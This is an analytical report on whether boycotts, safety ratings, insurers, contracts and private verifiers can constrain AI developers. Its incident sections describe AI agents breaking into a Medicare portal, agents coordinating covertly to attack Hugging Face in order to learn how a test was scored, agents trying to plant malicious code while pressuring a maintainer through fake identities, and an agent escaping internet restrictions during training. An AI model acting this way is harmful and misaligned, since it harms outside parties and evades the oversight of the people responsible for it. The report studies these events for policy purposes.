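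The QuitGPT boycott campaign reported more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* notes that this figure combines people who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared the news on social media. Even if all 2.5 million had been users who left for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of the about 900 million weekly users it had at the time.

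ChatGPT's later growth more than made up for any users it lost. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing researcher at the University of Maryland, said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the campaign began, while Anthropic's rose sharply (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum*, 2026). The ChatGPT app passed a billion monthly users in May. By November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sacra, an investor research firm.

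OpenAI reached a billion weekly users later than it had planned. On 28 July The Information reported that the company was close to that number, seven months after its target date. The boycott can't explain why OpenAI missed the target, because it began in late February, after the target date had passed. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* attributes the delay to stronger competition.

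Anthropic gained more than OpenAI lost. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT then regained the lead, but Huang found that the gap stayed much narrower than before. Claude's share of the American audience rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later. The boycott explains only part of this growth. Card data in EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* show that new subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, when Anthropic was also launching products and advertising heavily. In June, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58% of the 1,999 American users surveyed in Zou's *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026).

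Chatbot boycotts are easy to join and abandon because users give up little by taking part. Harvard-led research on the card spending of 174 million Americans found that consumers increasingly treat the main chatbots as close substitutes, and that switching jumps when a company releases a major new model. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, adds that the four large providers in the study keep only 20 to 45% of their subscribers for a year. With so many people leaving anyway, the effect of a boycott lasting a few months is hard to detect. Most boycotters also have no subscription to cancel, since few Americans pay for AI.

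The campaign may have achieved more through embarrassment than through lost revenue. On 2 March, three days after announcing the agreement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed it. OpenAI then added a term on surveillance that also covered personal data bought commercially. The amended contract barred autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control, as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out. Employees and journalists were criticising OpenAI at the same time, so nobody can say how much of this the boycott achieved. Earlier boycotts show a similar pattern. The sociologist Brayden King found that, in American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, companies conceded something in roughly a quarter of the cases that got national press coverage, and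 that damage to reputation mattered more than lost sales.

Users who moved to Claude for ethical reasons may not have known everything about its maker, Anthropic, which reviewers for the AI Safety Index also criticised for "questionable military engagements". A boycott helps the public only if the alternative is better on the point in dispute, and most consumers cannot easily check whether it is.

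### Whether a label has made any system safer

Ratings have made other products safer. In 2012 American car insurers introduced a crash test in which only a corner of the car hits a barrier. Many models did badly, and manufacturers redesigned them. That test measures the car itself, and anyone can repeat it. Evidence on ratings that depend on inspectors is more disputed. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display their hygiene grades. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that a salmonella outbreak before the change explained the apparent fall.

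There is little sign that ratings have had such an effect on AI companies. Between the first AI Safety Index in 2024 and the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in 2026, helped by a more detailed safety framework, but it published that framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It would probably have had to write something similar without the Index.

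One of Steam's labeling rules could directly improve safety. If a game generates content while someone is playing, the developer has to describe the guardrails that stop it from producing illegal material, and players can report failures. A developer with no guardrails would have to add some or lie. Valve hasn't published figures showing whether games became safer.

The most plausible success for ratings involves Meta's chatbot. In August 2025 Common Sense Media reported that the chatbot had discussed suicide and self-harm in harmful ways with test accounts registered to teenagers. A day after the Washington Post covered the findings, Meta said it would train its AI not to discuss those subjects with teenagers and to direct them to expert help. This change to the chatbot's behavior addressed what the testers had found. But Meta was also under pressure from politicians and prosecutors. Reuters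 had revealed two weeks earlier that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic conversations with children, a senator had opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general had sent warning letters to AI companies.

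## Whether these constraints reach the developers of the most capable models

Common Sense Media could test Meta's chatbot because anyone could open an account and use it. The most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during training, testing or other internal work, when the systems had no customers. These incidents are therefore a hard test of whether unions, insurers, buyers, professional bodies and labels can influence the companies that build frontier models.

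### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI used an internal AI agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

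OpenAI's security team searched billions of past test and training runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

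None of the five constraints limited this agent. Services Australia was the agent's target and had no purchase contract to enforce. OpenAI used the agent internally and did not sell it, so no label described it, and the company's engineers do not need a licence. An insurer could not have charged more because of the incident during the weeks before OpenAI found it.

OpenAI acted slowly, but before the Australian government did. On 10 November the government announced plans for a new AI regulator and compulsory reporting of breaches (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not report cyber incidents quickly. A government review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent one's own AI model from causing harm (Information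 Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by launching tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents' written reasoning showed that they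 knew the attack was outside their task and unethical.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rating of ChatGPT would have given no information about that model, and customers could not have refused to buy it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

A union contract would probably not have helped either. The DeepMind organisers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, but nobody at OpenAI had proposed attacking Hugging Face, so researchers had no such project to refuse. A right to report safety problems without punishment might be more useful, if staff notice the problem in time.

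An insurer may still have to pay if a court awards damages against OpenAI, but there is no public evidence that an insurer's terms affected how the company ran the test. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and letting in outside investigators. California's lawsuit came four months after the attack.

### A test by the UK government

In late July, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and AISI had disabled the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was responsible for 17 of the actions.

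In the worst case, a Claude agent tried to add malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no harm from the incident.

One contract did apply to this incident, the terms of service of GitHub, which hosts the software project. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken those terms and helped remove what the agents had left behind. The terms did not stop the agents, but the maintainer did by checking the code, which is ordinary good practice in software work that no professional body enforces.

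The test also shows the limits of relying on a model's training. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because until then it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

### Why the levers miss training and testing

Most of these constraints take effect late in a model's development. Buyers set conditions when there is a product to buy, raters test what the public can use, and professional bodies discipline people who rely on a model's answers. The agents in these incidents could do harm long before that stage because they already had tools and, by accident or design, a route to the internet.

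Companies' own rules have a similar gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it manages the most serious risks under Californian and EU law, applies to models it has released. It covers models used internally only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight.

Even the developer may not know what has happened in its own tests. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems. The search missed some records that also involved internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. If an insurer or a hospital had asked Anthropic in the spring whether Claude had ever broken into an outside system, an honest answer would have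 been wrong.

Anthropic's safety checks before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside firm. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Anthropic now sets conditions that outside testers must meet before they can run an unreleased model without its cybersecurity filters. These are purchasing conditions applied to testing, but Anthropic imposes them itself and can change them.

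Large customers could try to extend their contracts in the same way. The US General Services Administration's clause requires notice when a supplier weakens the guardrails on a model that the government uses. The agency could extend the clause to require notice when any of the supplier's models breaks out of a test. Developers would probably resist, because they would have to report on research that the customer had not paid for.

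### What outside investigators could see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in three researchers. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

How much Wijk and colleagues found depended on how much OpenAI showed them. They had planned to stay for two days and use about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. The company then invited them back twice, and by the last visit they had about 1,300 records, covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They say the extra visits substantially changed and expanded their report. The public learned from that report how many agents had taken part and why, in much more detail than an outsider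 could have worked out.

But OpenAI fixed the period the researchers could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The scope excluded the company's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, and similar incidents during training since May. The researchers could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

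One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can demand evidence from an airline. METR has asked for some of this access. It wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

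Anthropic chose to give METR better terms for its investigation of the four Claude incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's staff.

METR also checked Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR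 to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

A reader of the public report could not have known this, so outside review corrected a misleading impression. But what the public learns from such reviews still depends on the company. In a second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public cannot check the estimate.

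Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so it is unclear whether METR's review made a difference.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has also restrained itself. In August it disclosed that it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When the system raises an alert, staff must stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

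About a month later, on 20 September, an agent in training got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed this was impossible. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October with its training environments cut off from the live internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

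The pause had a real effect, because the agent's route doesn't exist when the training system has no live connection. But OpenAI found the gap only after an agent had used it, and the company alone decided when the fix was good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its safety rules, an internal group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting those rules.

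Nobody could make OpenAI's competitors pause too. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). METR's October review makes that claim less convincing. President Trump also ruled out government pressure in September, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). As with safety research, a company that pauses alone bears the whole burden, while its competitors share any benefit.

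### Giving private oversight legal force

Several proposals would keep private experts as the inspectors but give them powers that METR lacks. The best-known is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would decide what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every AI company the law covers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

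The private regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect the companies and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would check their results and could take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that this would combine government authority with the technical skill and speed of private firms. Clark's company would be one of the customers, so the amount of choice the scheme gives customers deserves a close look.

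Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). Government would again license the private bodies, but developers could choose whether to seek their certificate. A developer that met their standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

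This reward is worth a lot to a developer that fears being sued whenever a criminal uses its chatbot. It would have helped little in the incidents of 2026, because no customer had misused the models. Even with a certificate, OpenAI would still have been liable for what its own agents did to Hugging Face. That is good for deterrence, but it would give a developer worried mainly about its own tests less reason to join.

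In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar bill, SB 813, in 2025. Its first version would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers and given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Critics of such a defence point out that injured people would bear the losses from a certifier's mistakes. The bill did not pass that year, and a revised version would have put "independent verification organizations" under a new state commission. Fathom, a non-profit that backs the idea, has also promoted it in other states. At the start of 2026, no state had a working system of licensed verifiers. The federal FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, is still in committee.

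Trout, who favours compulsory insurance, thinks verification schemes "reinvent the wheel", since insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. Insurance also has the advantage that an insurer may have to pay if a developer it approved causes an accident, while a verifier has already collected its fee.

### Who pays the inspector

The main objection to all these schemes is that inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect will compete by being lenient. Credit rating agencies are the usual example. Banks that created mortgage-backed securities paid an agency to rate them and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The official American inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's, one of the main agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

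Hadfield and Clark reply that the government would supervise the private regulators by their results and could remove the licence of one that failed. Ball's scheme also gives developers a reason to avoid lenient bodies. A developer's protection from lawsuits depends on a certificate from a licensed body, and the developer could lose that protection if the body lost its licence.

This reply is convincing for accidents that happen often enough to count, but weaker for rare disasters, because a lenient inspector can have a perfect record until the first one. Top-rated mortgage securities also looked safe while house prices were rising. Compulsory reporting of near misses, such as agents breaking out of tests, would give a government incidents to count before a disaster. Under such a rule, Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach weeks earlier, though not before OpenAI had found it.

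Changing who pays the inspector may work better. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. A government could set up a similar fund for AI audits, financed by a levy on developers. METR avoids the conflict of interest by refusing payment, but a small non-profit can't inspect every developer all year without being paid.

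An AI model's safety is also harder to measure than smoke, and few people have the skills to judge it. The Australian Computer Society asked about its government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?" Inspectors who test models for dangerous skills can also cause accidents. AISI's staff gave the agents their internet access, and an outside firm built the exercises in which Claude reached real systems. A licensing law would therefore need to set safety standards for the verifiers' tests as well as for the developers' models.
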